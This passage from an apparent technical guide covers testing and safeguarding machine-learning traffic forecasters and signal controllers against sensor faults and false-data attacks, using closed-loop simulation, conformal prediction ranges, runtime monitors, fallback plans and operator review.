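An attacker may not need the centre's own model, because an attack developed on a substitute model, or surrogate, can also work on the target. Such an attack is said to *transfer*. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), a study of machine learning in general, links transfer to three factors: how strongly the target responds to small changes in its input, how closely the two models agree on which changes do most harm, and the variability of the loss that the attacker optimises. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*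 (2022), a survey of poisoning research, adds that an attack is more effective when the surrogate is about as complex as the target, and less effective when the attacker knows little about the target's input features.

Zhang cites a 2025 paper by Wang, Wang, Hong and Ban, *Transferability in data poisoning attacks on spatiotemporal traffic forecasting models*, to show that poisoning attacks on traffic forecasters transfer between model designs without the attacker having access to the target model. Zhang's own transfer tests used false live data. False readings developed on any one of the five models increased the corridor error of each of the other four, though by less than readings developed on the target itself.

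Keeping the model secret is therefore weak protection, especially if the centre's forecaster uses a published design. Averaging several models helped with sensor faults, but it may help less against an attacker if the models respond to false data in similar ways.

The centre can test for poisoning by training two versions of its forecaster, one on the original archive and one on a copy containing the falsifications described in its threat model. It then runs both on the same clean, held-out days and checks them against the limits for each decision. The centre should score the Friday example on Friday evenings at that corridor, because a weekly average would dilute the effect. The test needs an archive that the centre knows to be clean, so the centre has to make a protected copy of the original records before anyone suspects an attack.

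## Testing how forecast errors spread through routing and signals

A replay test compares each prediction with recorded traffic, which the prediction cannot affect. On a real road, a prediction can change a sign, some drivers then leave the motorway, and the detectors measure the traffic that remains. An offline error score does not account for this cycle, called the *closed loop*.

A useful forecast can therefore score badly. Suppose the illustrative centre's forecaster correctly predicts that the motorway section will take 7 minutes if nobody intervenes. The sign then diverts enough drivers to keep the time down to 5.5 minutes, so the forecast is scored as 1.5 minutes out. If the centre later retrains the model on that day's data, the model learns that such a build-up clears by itself. A wrong forecast can also come true. If the forecaster wrongly predicts heavy traffic on the alternative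 road, the signal software gives that road longer greens, and navigation services detect the shorter waits and send more drivers there.

### A closed-loop test, step by step

To measure how forecast errors affect traffic on the road, the centre needs a simulation in which traffic responds to the forecast. The centre's figures are again illustrative.

1. **Build the traffic simulator.** A microscopic simulator, such as the open-source program SUMO, moves each vehicle individually, so queues take up road space and can block a junction. The centre models the motorway section, the exit, the alternative road and its signals. It adjusts the model until it reproduces measured flows and travel times, both on ordinary days and on days with a diversion.
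2. **Take measurements.** Every five minutes, software reads the simulated detectors. It stores the true traffic state separately.
3. **Inject the error.** The software changes the readings on their way to the forecaster, for example by fixing the third motorway detector at 20 mph for half an hour. A second set of runs changes the forecast itself, which shows how much error the rest of the system can absorb from any model.
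4. **Run the forecaster**, with the same gap-filling software and data delays as in operation.
5. **Apply the decision rule.** The software sets the sign by the centre's existing diversion rule, including its condition on the flow on the alternative road.
6. **Let drivers respond.** Each driver who passes the sign follows it with a set probability, such as 5, 20 or 50 percent. The others keep to their usual route or follow a simulated navigation service.
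7. **Advance the simulator by five minutes and return to step 2.** The detector readings now include the effect of the diversion.
8. **Repeat the run without the injected error**, using the same random vehicle arrivals. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the error.

The centre needs 540 pairs of runs to cover every combination of three compliance rates, three levels of demand, six kinds of error and ten sets of random arrivals.

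Tests must measure results from the true traffic state. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) do this in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, which tests a signal controller with false vehicle reports. If they had used the reported state, the queue would have included vehicles that did not exist.

| Measure | Calculation | Centre's limit |
|---|---|---|
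| Queue length | Longest queue at each critical point | 40 vehicles on the motorway exit |
| Delay | Extra vehicle-minutes compared with the paired run, listed by road | 400 per mistake, with time lost to a false diversion counted double |
| Emergency travel time | Time for a simulated ambulance, sent every five minutes on each route | 1 minute more than in the paired run |
| Recovery time | From the end of the injected error until queues and travel times match the paired run | 15 minutes |

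The earlier example of an overloaded alternative road would fail on recovery time because the queue took 18 minutes to clear after the diversion ended.

Each limit has to apply to each place separately. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) links a forecaster, an anomaly detector and a signal controller in one chain and sets limits for the result. The average queue may not exceed 50 vehicles per junction, the expected longest wait may not exceed 120 seconds, and throughput must stay above 80 percent of a baseline. The queue limit would allow a queue of 200 vehicles at one of the 16 junctions if the other 15 had 40 each, since (200 + 15 × 40) ÷ 16 = 50.

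### A false delay on one of two routes

A small example shows why averages are poor outcome measures. Each morning, 1,000 drivers choose between two routes. If *x* drivers take route A and *y* take route B, the travel times in minutes are:

A: 10 + x/100

B: 12 + y/100

Drivers switch to the faster route until both routes take 16 minutes, with 600 drivers on A and 400 on B.

Now a false report adds 4 minutes to the displayed time for route A. Drivers switch routes until the displayed times are equal, so 14 + x/100 = 12 + y/100, which gives 400 drivers on A and 600 on B. Both routes appear to take 18 minutes. A actually takes 14 minutes and B takes 18, so the mean travel time over all drivers is (400 × 14 + 600 × 18) ÷ 1,000 = 16.4 minutes.

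| False delay on A | Drivers on A and B | True times | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 and 400 | 16 and 16 minutes | 16.0 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 500 and 500 | 15 and 17 minutes | 16.0 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 400 and 600 | 14 and 18 minutes | 16.4 minutes |

The 4-minute error raises the mean by only 2.5 percent but puts 50 percent more traffic on route B. The 2-minute error does not change the mean, although B carries 25 percent more traffic. The mean barely moves because the time saved by drivers who stay on A offsets most of the time lost on B.

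The formula also puts no limit on how many vehicles route B can carry. If B can carry only 500 in that period, the 4-minute error leaves 100 vehicles queuing. At 25 feet each, they form a queue almost half a mile long, which may extend across a junction that an ambulance needs.

The result depends heavily on who believes the false report. Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 drivers use the service that displays it. If the other 600 know the true times, they fill the space the 400 leave on route A, so the split stays at 600 and 400 and the error does no harm. If the other 600 instead keep to their habits, with 360 on A and 240 on B, nothing offsets the shift, and the split becomes 400 and 600, as bad as when everyone believed the report. The same 40 percent compliance rate can therefore produce no effect or the full effect, so a closed-loop test also has to specify what the other drivers know.

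### Oscillation

Even accurate data can cause problems if many drivers act on the same old information. Suppose a new group of 1,000 drivers sets out in each round, and the service displays travel times from the previous round. Again, 400 drivers follow the display and 600 keep to their habits. If route A was slightly slower last time, all 400 followers choose B. Route A then carries 360 drivers and takes 13.6 minutes, while B carries 640 and takes 18.4 minutes. The next 400 followers see those times and choose A, so A takes 17.6 minutes and B takes 14.4. In the following round, the followers choose B again.

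The swings continue indefinitely, and the drivers who follow the service's advice are on the slower route every time. They average 18 minutes, 2 minutes more than if nobody had consulted the service. The average for all drivers rises by only about 0.75 minutes.

Drivers usually respond less sharply. Let *k* be the number who switch for each minute of displayed difference, and let *e* be the number of drivers on A above the balanced 600. The difference in travel time is e/50 minutes, so in the next round:

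e(next) = (1 − k/50) × e(now)

If k is 40, an excess of 100 drivers shrinks to 20 and then to 4. If k is 80, the excess goes from 100 to −60 to 36, overshooting zero but settling over time. If k is above 100, each swing is larger than the one before, until no followers are left to switch.

Delay makes this worse. If the displayed times are one round older, the rule becomes e(next) = e(now) − (k/50) × e(previous), and the swings die out only if k is below 50. A response of 80 drivers per minute, which settled with fresher data, now produces growing swings. A stable system could therefore become unstable if the centre adds a slower data supplier or if more drivers start to follow the sign.

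A forecaster could in principle avoid the problem by predicting the traffic that will result from its own message. In the example, 16 minutes for both routes is the only forecast that remains true after drivers respond. An ordinary forecaster is trained to extend past traffic, so nothing in its training leads it to that forecast. The centre can test for oscillation by injecting one short error and continuing the run for several hours to see whether the sign settles or keeps switching on and off.

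### Simulated false data in routing

Researchers have studied false routing data on larger networks, almost entirely in simulation. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, March 2026) models the problem as a game. The attacker adds false delays to the reported travel times of any roads. The defender sees only the reported times, including those from the last few steps, and decides whether to raise an alert. A correct alert stops the false data, and each false alarm carries a fixed penalty.

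They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. The procedure starts with no attack and no defence:

1. Reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, trains an attacker against the current defender.
2. It then trains a defender against the current mix of attackers.
3. The software adds both to the collection and recalculates the best mix for each side.
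4. The cycle repeats until new strategies bring little improvement.

The tests used two artificial road networks, with 6 and 20 junctions, and a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road links. On the three networks, the trained defence kept total travel time 4, 34 and 14 percent lower than the best alternative defence. The trained attack was 11 to 22 percent more effective than the best alternative attack, so a defence tested only against the simpler attacks would have looked stronger than it was.

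The paper is less clear about the remaining damage. Its results section describes limiting deviations from normal travel time "by" 35, 24 and 38 percent, while its conclusion describes limiting them "to" 34 percent. "To" is probably the intended meaning, in which case the worst attack still added about 24 to 38 percent to total travel time before the alert ended it. That is far more than the 2.5 percent in the two-route example, partly because this attacker sees every vehicle and can falsify data for every road.

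Other assumptions favour the defender. Demand between each pair of places varies by only ±0.05 percent from run to run, so normal days are almost identical and an attack is easy to detect. Eghtesad and colleagues argue that the penalty for false alarms will train the defender to ignore genuine jams, but they report no test with crashes or large events. The alert also ends the attack immediately, whereas a real centre would first have to identify the false data.

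An alert is more useful if it also shows which roads are affected. *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (Yu, Thorpe and colleagues, 2024) covers where to place a few trusted sensors, such as surveillance drones, to tell different attacks apart. "Data poisoning" here means false live data. The method first calculates the best routing under each possible attack. It then groups the attacks that call for similar routing, because attacks that lead to the same routing decision do not need to be told apart. Finally, it places sensors where they best distinguish between the groups.

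The test used a model of Anaheim, California, with 416 junctions and 914 road links, divided into 27 postal areas. Each of 27 possible attacks added false traffic in one area. Sensors in five areas were enough to bring the routing cost close to the best achievable, while randomly placed sensors could leave it much higher. Most areas did not matter because the eight routes in the test did not pass through them.

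The principle is sound, but the figure of five areas is unlikely to apply in another city. The simulated attacks are also easy to detect, because by the paper's formula the average false volume on an affected road is 30 times the road's capacity, which a simple range check would reject. A false increase of 20 percent would be much harder to detect. For the illustrative centre, the study supports putting independent cameras on the motorway section and the alternative road before covering the rest of the network.

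### False reports and failed sensors at traffic signals

Most research on false data in traffic signal control studies controllers that act on current measurements, without a separate forecast. It shows how wrong traffic data can cause queues, but not how often a forecasting model would make the same errors.

The best-known early study, *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2018), examined I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that times signals using positions and speeds broadcast by vehicles. Field tests in Arizona and California had found that I-SIG cut total delay by 26.6 percent. In simulation, false data from a single vehicle raised total delay by up to 68.1 percent. At that maximum, delay would be 23.4 percent higher than without the system, since (1 − 0.266)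 × 1.681 = 1.234.

Another simulation used the map of a real junction and traffic counts from an hour of video. Queues in the left-turn lanes spilled over and blocked whole approaches, and 22 percent of vehicles took more than 7 minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute, even though the signal hardware enforced the minimum and maximum green times throughout. Chen and colleagues recommended more robust algorithms, more powerful roadside computers, and checks against sensors that the road authority controls.

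Later work examined controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) found that simulated vehicles could shorten their own trips by colluding to send false reports, though the benefit shrank as more vehicles joined.

The October 2026 study by Saleh and colleagues simulated false vehicle reports on one approach to a single junction in Cologne and measured the delay on each approach. The average wait across the junction rose from 5.3 seconds to 15.4 with up to 10 false vehicles per lane, and to 27.2 with up to 20. With up to 10, the wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the falsified approach but rose from 3.2 to 14.8 on the others. Attackers who knew the controller in detail did little more damage than those who didn't, so keeping its design secret would again give little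 protection.

Even the worst of these averages is below the 38.9 seconds that the study gives for fixed signal timing, but fixed timing may be a weak baseline. Without false data, the learned controller's wait is 86 percent lower than with fixed timing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a learned controller reduced delay by only 11 to 31 percent compared with optimised actuated control, which adjusts the greens as vehicles arrive. If a similar margin applied in Cologne, a well-tuned conventional signal would have an average wait of 6 to 8 seconds, about half the learned controller's average under the milder attack.

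Missing sensors can do more damage than noise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, simulated one conventional queue-based controller, Max-pressure, and two learned ones, MPLight and CoLight, on networks of 12 junctions in Jinan and 16 in Hangzhou. The table gives average travel times in seconds for one traffic dataset from each city. Fixed timing, which needs no sensors, gives 428 seconds in Jinan and 496 in Hangzhou.

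| Network and controller | Random noise | One side of each junction lost | Two sides lost | Two sides lost, then reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, max-pressure | 313 | 352 | 1,060 | 432 |
| Jinan, MPLight | 418 | 552 | 1,046 | 867 |
| Jinan, CoLight | 483 | 343 | 699 | 649 |
| Hangzhou, max-pressure | 356 | 530 | 1,187 | 440 |
| Hangzhou, MPLight | 355 | 479 | 868 | 395 |
| Hangzhou, CoLight | 971 | 418 | 625 | 415 |

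When the west- and east-facing sensors are lost, every controller does worse than fixed timing, both here and on the study's three other Jinan and Hangzhou datasets. The software replaces the missing readings with zeros, so the controllers probably treat both approaches as empty and give most of the green time to the other road. Max-pressure tolerates noise well but has the longest travel times when these sensors are lost, so a test with noise alone would have ranked it near the top.

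The last column shows MDRC, a model that estimates the missing readings before they reach the controller. With MDRC, travel times are shorter than under fixed timing in 9 of the 15 combinations of dataset and controller. Like the gap-filling methods for forecasting models, it requires information about which sensors have failed.

The same paper is one of the few to report emergency vehicles separately. On a Cologne network, noisy inputs raise their travel time from 20 to 25 seconds under MPLight but lower it from 25 to 15 seconds under max-pressure. Under MPLight with noise, the waiting time equals the travel time, which would mean that the vehicles never moved. These figures are too odd to support any conclusion about ambulances, and they probably come from too few vehicles. A centre should simulate enough emergency trips to report the slowest ones reliably.

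Smaller measurement errors seem to matter less. *CoordLight* (2026) trained a controller on perfect data and then added errors of 10, 20 and 30 metres to the measured position of the leading vehicle. Performance declined gradually, again in simulations of Jinan and Hangzhou.

Queues may also reveal tampering with the signals themselves. In *Machine Learning for Cyber-Attack Identification from Traffic Flows*, Zhou, Jacquet and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker turning signals in Daytona Beach, Florida, all green or all red. The best indicators were jam length and the longest time vehicles stood still. The most accurate model in the paper's results classified 81 percent of intervals correctly (the abstract gives 85 percent). Because the model classifies every 10-second interval, that accuracy could still mean hundreds of false alerts a day.

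### Field evidence, compliance and demand

Very little of this evidence comes from public roads. Field tests of I-SIG measured its benefit, but the harm from false data has only been simulated, so the 23.4 percent figure combines field and simulation results. The routing demonstrations on Google Maps and Waze did not measure how many other drivers changed route or what happened on the roads they chose.

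Li and colleagues also connected MDRC to roadside radars and a commercial signal controller at a working junction. Over 9.16 hours, the system produced a decision in 99.79 percent of one-second cycles and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. This is good evidence that the equipment works together. However, they reported no queue lengths or delays, and they tested sensor failures offline, using an hour of recorded data.

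The simulated results rest on particular assumptions about drivers and demand:

| Study | How drivers respond | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Eghtesad and colleagues | All see the same false times but choose partly at random | Almost constant |
| Yu, Thorpe and colleagues | A central planner assigns every trip | Background traffic at half of capacity on every road |
| Chen and colleagues | One junction, so no other route | One hour of counts for the real junction |
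| Saleh and colleagues | One junction, so no other route | One pattern, scaled up and down by 20 percent |
| Li and colleagues | Trips have fixed start and end points | One-hour runs from recorded traffic |

The assumption that drivers choose routes partly at random has a large effect on the results. In the model by Eghtesad and colleagues, a parameter θ sets how closely drivers follow the reported times. If two routes take equally long and a false report adds 4 minutes to one, the share of drivers who still choose it is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4θ)). That is 40 percent when θ is 0.1 per minute and 2 percent when θ is 1, so the same false report can cause a mild shift or an almost complete one. Drivers in a single-junction model cannot change route, so the model may overstate the delay at the junction and cannot show a queue moving to another road.

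Traffic demand affects both the harm an attack causes and how large that harm appears on different measures. In the Cologne simulation, the stronger attack multiplied the average wait by 7.1 when traffic was 20 percent lighter than usual and by 3.2 when it was 20 percent heavier. The wait under attack was still longer in the heavier traffic, at 26.3 seconds against 20.9, because the normal wait was longer too. The simulation scaled a single demand pattern up and down, so it did not test changes in where people are going. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) notes that few studies test learned signals across different times of day, weekdays and weekends, or systematic shifts in demand.

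In the illustrative centre's earlier false diversion, 20 percent of motorway drivers followed the sign, and a queue grew on the alternative road. That road has room for only 12.5 percent of motorway drivers, so a simulation with 10 percent compliance would have shown no lasting queue. The centre should measure compliance in its past diversions and run simulations at rates well above the highest it finds.

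## Limiting harm in operation: uncertainty estimates, monitors and fallback plans

Tests before deployment cannot include every crash, fault or attack, so the illustrative centre also needs protection while the forecaster is running. It can put a margin of error on each forecast and check the incoming data. If the margin is too wide or the data look wrong, it can switch to a simpler way of controlling traffic. The centre's figures are again illustrative.

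### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to put a range around its next forecast. The usual version, *split* conformal prediction, works with any forecaster. For the average speed on the five-mile motorway section, the centre would:

1. Set aside records that the developers did not use for training, because errors on the training data would be too small.
2. Run the forecaster on 999 past cases from those records and note each absolute error.
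3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 900th smallest for 90 percent coverage. Suppose it is 7 mph.
5. Add 7 mph to each new forecast and subtract 7 mph from it.

A forecast of 60 mph then has a range of 53–67 mph. The whole range is above the 50 mph diversion threshold, so the sign stays blank. A forecast of 40 mph has a range of 33–47 mph, which is all below the threshold, so the software may divert traffic if the alternative road has room. A forecast of 55 mph has a range of 48–62 mph, which includes the threshold, so the decision goes to an operator.

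The 900th error works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 900 of those places are inside the range. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give the general formula for *n* past errors and an allowed miss rate α:

coverage = ⌈n(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)

The brackets mean "round up". With n = 999 and α = 0.1, coverage is 900 ÷ 1,000, or exactly 90 percent.

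That figure applies only to the quantity whose errors the centre sorted. If the centre built a separate 90 percent range for each of the five detectors, and their errors were independent, all five ranges would contain the true values only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). The centre should therefore calibrate a range directly for the section's average speed or travel time.

### When 90 percent coverage fails

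The calculation assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the past errors and the new one would be just as likely in any other order. Traffic errors rarely satisfy this, since a forecast that is badly wrong at 5:00 pm is probably still wrong at 5:05. 999 consecutive five-minute errors also cover only three and a half days. Taking three errors a day for 333 days would give the same number from a much wider range of conditions.

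Coverage can fall sharply during incidents without much effect on the average. Suppose traffic flows freely 95 percent of the time, and the range contains the actual value in 93 percent of those cases but in only 33 percent of cases during congestion. Overall coverage is still 0.95 × 93 + 0.05 × 33 = 90 percent. The centre should therefore report coverage during crashes, closures and storms separately.

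Neighbouring detectors cause another problem because the errors of the whole network may not be exchangeable even when each detector's errors are, as Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delving into Non-Exchangeability for Conformal Prediction in Graph-Structured Multivariate Time Series*. Even so, plain split conformal prediction covered 89.5 to 90.6 percent of values, against a 90 percent target, on METR-LA and three PEMS datasets. Their method, which separates network-wide trends in the errors from local variation, made the ranges 6 to 14 percent narrower at similar coverage. But the forecasts were for only one step ahead, and the averages do not show whether the misses happened at the same time. With 300 detectors, 90 percent coverage could mean 30 misses in every time step, or 300 misses in one time step out of ten.

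Average coverage across a city can also hide poor coverage in one area. *CONTINA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calibrated forecasts of hourly taxi demand in New York on December data and used them from January to April. In April, standard conformal ranges covered 89.8 percent of values overall but only 71.9 percent in the worst region. Taxi demand behaves differently from road speed, but the centre should still check coverage on each diversion corridor.

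An attack can defeat the method. In Zhang's case study, false readings led an undefended model to predict 31 mph on a clear motorway. A margin of 7 mph gives a range of 24–38 mph, all of it below the threshold, so the false forecast would trigger a diversion without going to an operator.

A stuck detector causes a similar failure. If it reads 20 mph all afternoon and the forecaster predicts 20 mph, the recorded error is zero. Conformal prediction measures disagreement between forecasts and later measurements, so it gives no protection when both are wrong in the same way.

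### Adaptive ranges

Adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès proposed, widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success:

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the measured value fell outside the last range and 0 if it fell inside. A lower α gives a wider range, and the step size γ sets how fast α changes. A larger step adapts faster but makes the ranges less stable. *When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on safety analysis with learned models, describes the same trade-off.

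With their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers α by 0.0045. Twelve misses in a row, or an hour of five-minute forecasts, raise the coverage level only from 90 to 95.4 percent. With a step of 0.05, the range becomes unlimited after three misses, so after 15 minutes every decision would go to an operator. Returning to the starting level then takes 27 successes, or more than two hours. Forecasting an hour ahead adds another delay, because the centre doesn't know whether a forecast missed until the hour has passed.

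The method's guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it covers only the long-run average miss rate. At the smaller step size, the actual miss rate over *T* forecasts differs from the target by at most 181/*T*. For a year of five-minute forecasts, this bound is 0.2 percentage points. For a single day it is 63 points, so the method guarantees almost nothing about the miss rate during a crash.

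Newer methods respond faster. Yang and colleagues adjust the step size separately for each region, and their ranges covered 89.4 percent in the worst region in April, compared with 88.9 percent for the original adaptive method. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports coverage near 90 percent after a sudden shift that other methods struggled with. But the data were synthetic, and the paper averages coverage over 250 steps. At five minutes a step, that is almost 21 hours, so an hour of misses after a crash might not show in the average.

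None of these methods helps if an attacker also falsifies the later measurements, since the software would then record a success.

### A framework that joins forecasts, alarms and signals

The signal-control framework that Chandra and colleagues published in February 2026, STREAM-RL, uses uncertainty throughout. It has three stages:

1. A graph-based forecaster predicts traffic in each area and estimates its own uncertainty. When it combines information from neighbouring areas, it gives more weight to those with less uncertain estimates. The software then groups areas with similar past errors and calculates an adaptive conformal range for each group.
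2. An anomaly detector divides each error by the estimated uncertainty and compares the result with errors from normal periods. It applies a statistical correction meant to limit false alarms even when neighbouring areas behave alike.
3. A signal controller trained by reinforcement learning receives the forecasts, uncertainties and alarms. It uses a learned model of traffic to predict the result of each action. It also has a learned score, called a Lyapunov function, for how far traffic is from an acceptable state. If an action would not lower the score enough, the software adjusts the action.

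On taxi data from Beijing, the ranges covered 91.4 percent of values, against a target of 90 percent. The detector found 17 of 23 documented incidents. The controller was tested separately on a simulated grid of 16 junctions. The table gives the share of simulated episodes in which the controller broke none of the limits on queues, waiting times and throughput.

| Controller | Episodes with no limit broken |
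|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 58% |
| Max-pressure | 72% |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 69% |
| Full framework | 95.2% |
| Framework without uncertainty estimates | 88.0% |
| Framework without the Lyapunov check | 71.4% |

The last two rows are useful evidence that a controller can benefit from knowing how uncertain a forecast is. Chandra and colleagues call the 95.2 percent a "safety rate", but the simulation did not measure crashes or injuries, and about one episode in 21 still broke a limit.

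The formal guarantees depend on conditions that a real road may not meet. The coverage result assumes that the link between past and present traffic fades quickly, and it applies to a long-run average. The alarm result needs calibration data from normal periods. The controller's guarantee requires the average error of its traffic model to stay below 0.089, and the measured error was 0.074. The proof also uses the learned model's sensitivity in place of the sensitivity of real traffic, which nobody had measured. During a crash or sensor failure, when the guarantee is most needed, the model's error could rise above the 0.089 limit.

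Some details need checking before anyone builds on the work. The adaptive update appears twice in the paper, with opposite signs, and the version in the appendix would narrow the range after a miss. The paper reports a median detection time of 34.5 minutes after an incident starts, which is hard to reconcile with its rule that a detection must fall within 15 minutes of a documented event. That delay would also be more than twice the time the centre allows for clearing a false diversion.

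All the evidence comes from historical vehicle positions and simulation. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this and list fail-safe mechanisms, human override and a pilot with a city as future work.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks inputs or predictions during operation and flags any that should not be trusted. Each kind catches different faults, so the centre runs several.

| Monitor | Centre's rule | Example of what it misses |
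|---|---|---|
| Range check | Reject speeds outside 0–85 mph, or many vehicles at zero occupancy | A detector stuck at 60 mph |
| Repetition check | Flag three identical readings, recorded to a tenth of a mph | Slow drift |
| Detectors against probe data | Flag a difference above 15 mph in two successive intervals | False reports in both sources |
| Forecaster against a simple forecast | Flag a difference above 15 mph | Bad readings that mislead both |
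| Distance from training data | Flag an hour of readings that differs from 99 percent of ordinary hours | A detector stuck at a normal speed |

Comparing detectors with probe data is the best defence against the stuck detector, because the phones on that mile would still report 60 mph. This comparison is weakest at night, when few phones report. The centre also has to confirm that its data supplier doesn't fill gaps in the probe data with readings from the same detectors. The physics-based attack detector described earlier is a further check.

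The last monitor in the table measures how unusual the data are. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for a simulated line of automated vehicles that read traffic signs. It calculates the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average amount by which one set of values would have to move to match another. If four ordinary speeds are 58, 60, 62 and 64 mph and four live ones are 28, 31, 33 and 60 mph, matching them in order gives differences of 30, 29, 29 and 4 mph. The distance is their average, 23 mph.

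The software then resamples the data to estimate how often a distance that large would occur by chance. If the probability is below 0.01, the software treats the sign recognition as unreliable and the vehicle switches to a simpler driving mode. The same approach could flag a storm or a closure on the centre's roads. But the test only measures how unusual the data are, so it can flag a correct forecast or miss a wrong one. For the first few minutes after a crash, for example, the nearest detector may still show free-flowing traffic.

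### Missed faults and false alarms

Even with a threshold of 0.01, ordinary traffic would set off about 864 alarms a day (300 × 288 × 0.01) if the centre applied the threshold separately to 300 detectors every five minutes. As with the incident alerts, most alarms can be false because real faults are rare.

Suppose the centre checks the motorway section 100,000 times, which takes a little less than a year, and the data contain a serious fault in 100 of those checks.

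| Monitor setting | Faulty checks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: flags 1% of sound data | 95 of 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Less sensitive: flags 0.1% of sound data | 80 of 100 | 100 | 44% |
| Sensitive, but needs two flags in a row | 90 of 100 | 10 | 90% |

The third setting looks best, but its false-alarm count is correct only if false flags are independent. The same heavy rain might cause both flags, in which case the true count would be higher. The setting also adds five minutes to each detection.

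The best setting depends on what an alarm does. If it only prompts an operator to look at a camera, a false alarm takes up a minute or two of the operator's time, and the sensitive setting may be worthwhile. If it changes the signals on a busy road, the centre needs stronger evidence first.

Suppliers can also describe false alarms in a misleading way. Chandra and colleagues report that the expected share of false detections, calculated for each time step, was about 4 percent. In their formula, a step without an alarm counts as zero and a step with only false alarms counts as 100 percent. With 96 steps of 15 minutes in a day, a 4 percent average can mean false alarms in about four steps a day, even if no incident occurs. An agency should also ask for the number of false alarms per day.

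### Designing the fallback

A fallback plan is a simpler control mode used when the forecaster is not trusted. For signals, this is usually fixed timings, which are set in advance for each time of day and need no live data. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, every signal controller did worse than fixed timing once sensors failed on two sides of each junction. But fixed timing broke the limits in 42 percent of episodes in the February framework's simulation, so the fallback needs its own test. At the motorway exit, the separate queue detector has to keep working in fallback.

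The centre can also keep the last plan the software chose before the alarm. This avoids a sudden change, but the plan becomes less suitable as traffic changes. The centre keeps it for at most 10 minutes, the time the largest permitted forecast error takes to fill the free space on the exit. It must also check that the fault had not already affected the choice of that plan.

The diversion sign goes blank in fallback unless an operator sets a message or the closure list requires one. Blanking every sign without exception could remove a warning about a fire.

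The centre can also limit in advance how far the forecast can change the signal timing. Suppose the fixed plan gives the motorway exit 24 seconds of green in each 60-second cycle, and one vehicle leaves every 2 seconds of green, so the exit serves 12 vehicles a minute. If the centre lets the forecast remove at most 6 seconds, the exit still has enough green for 9 vehicles. If 12 still arrive each minute, the queue grows by 3 a minute, which is the most that the earlier requirement allows. The drawback is that the cross street gains at most 6 seconds, even when the exit is empty.

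The forecast may change the green time by only 2 seconds per cycle, so a wrong forecast needs three cycles to do its full damage. For the sign, the centre makes every automatic diversion expire after 15 minutes unless probe data confirm the slowdown, so a detector stuck at a low speed cannot keep drivers off a clear motorway for hours.

A minimum time between switches stops the system from alternating between two plans. The centre allows a new signal plan at most once every 15 minutes and diverts traffic again only after the sign has been blank for 15 minutes. Switches to fallback are exempt so that the rule does not delay the removal of an unsafe plan or message.

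Returning to normal control needs stricter conditions than leaving it. A forecaster that uses the last hour of readings still has bad data in its input for up to an hour after a technician repairs a detector. The centre therefore returns control only when:

- staff know what caused the alarm and have corrected it;
- all monitors have been clear for at least an hour;
- forecasts made during the fallback, without affecting traffic, have met the travel-time limits;
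- an operator approves the return, one corridor at a time.

An hour of accurate forecasts at 3 am is weak evidence that forecasts will be accurate in the morning rush. If the fault occurred in heavy traffic, the centre waits until traffic is similarly heavy to test the forecasts.

### What an operator can realistically catch

The conformal rule sends uncertain decisions to an operator, which helps only if the operator can make better decisions. Suppose 30 forecasts for one motorway section need an operator's decision during the four busiest hours of the day, or one every 8 minutes, and checking the cameras takes 2 minutes each time. That section then takes up a quarter of an operator's time during those hours, and ten such sections would need two and a half operators with no other duties.

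In a storm, all ten sections may need a decision at once. One operator would take 20 minutes to check them, while new forecasts arrive every five minutes. The centre must therefore decide in advance what a sign does when no operator responds. In this example, the sign stays as it is until any current diversion expires, and then goes blank.

Operators also tend to accept what a machine proposes, which is known as *automation bias*. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on this bias and found that it affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions do not prevent it. Much of that research comes from laboratory tasks and aviation, so it gives no error rate for a traffic control centre. Even so, the findings make an approval button weak evidence of safety, and they are a reason to doubt that telling operators in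 the manual to stay alert will satisfy the legal duty of human oversight.

The centre can measure how often its own operators reject wrong proposals. In a training simulator, it mixes 20 wrong proposals with far more correct ones and presents them at the pace of a normal shift. If operators reject 8 of the 20, the approval step stops about 40 percent of wrong proposals, and the centre should claim no more than that in its safety argument. It should also count how many correct proposals operators reject, since an operator who rejects everything would catch all the wrong ones.

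The screen could show operators the camera image and probe speeds before the software's proposal, so that they form their own view first. Operators also need regular practice at running the road without the forecaster, because a fallback will often begin during a crash or a storm.

### When the fallback itself causes harm

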